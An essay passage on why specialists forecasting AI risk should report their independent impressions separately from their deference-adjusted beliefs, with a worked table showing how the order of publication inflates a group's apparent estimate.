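However much a specialist adjusts an estimate, it helps to keep the original number. Lewis suggested this to stop readers from counting the same opinions twice, but the idea is older. According to *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rolf Nelson complained in 2008 that there was no accepted term for what each person thought before factoring in others' opinions. Finney asked readers of the blog Overcoming Bias to suggest one, and Yudkowsky proposed "independent impression". The usual name for the adjusted estimate is an "all-things-considered belief".

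Deference can be sensible for each person and still harm the group. Suppose five specialists study the evidence separately. One concludes that the risk is 20% and the other four conclude that it is 2%, so their readings average 5.6%. The one at 20% publishes first. Each of the others then publishes the average of their own reading and all the figures published so far:

| Order of publication | Own reading | Published estimate |
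|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 11% |
| 4 | 2% | 11% |
| 5 | 2% | 11% |

A reader sees four specialists who agree on exactly 11% and one who is even more worried, and can't tell that four of the five found little cause for alarm. The published figures average 12.8%, more than twice the average of the readings. If the most worried specialist had published last, they would have averaged only 2.7%. The order of publication, which has nothing to do with AI, would have changed the group's apparent estimate by a factor of almost five.

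The loss is worse if everyone defers completely. Suppose every member of a group reports the group's average of 10%. One member then finds evidence that would raise their own estimate to 30%. If that person still reports 10%, the average doesn't change and nobody else has a reason to ask what they found, so the group can't learn from its own members. A group that deferred completely to the public would have the same problem, because its published estimates would change only when public opinion did.

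If the five specialists had published their unadjusted estimates first, anyone could have averaged them, checked why one was so much higher, and then decided how much weight to give the public or the superforecasters. Each specialist could still have used an adjusted estimate for their own decisions.

It isn't always clear which beliefs count as your own. When Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed in 2009 that people separate their impressions from their beliefs, the economist Robin Hanson asked where to draw the line. Someone may have recently looked up a fact in an encyclopedia, or may vaguely remember looking it up long ago, but they didn't check it directly in either case. Specialists depend on other people's experiments for almost everything they know about AI, so they can't form an estimate entirely alone. A workable compromise is for them to include in their own impressions the reasons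 other people give, as far as they understand them, but not the mere fact that those people hold an opinion.

Surveys of specialists rarely distinguish between estimates made before and after accounting for other people's disagreement, so a reader can't tell whether a respondent's 10% has already been lowered for that reason. Organisers could ask for both estimates, which would also show how much specialists already defer.
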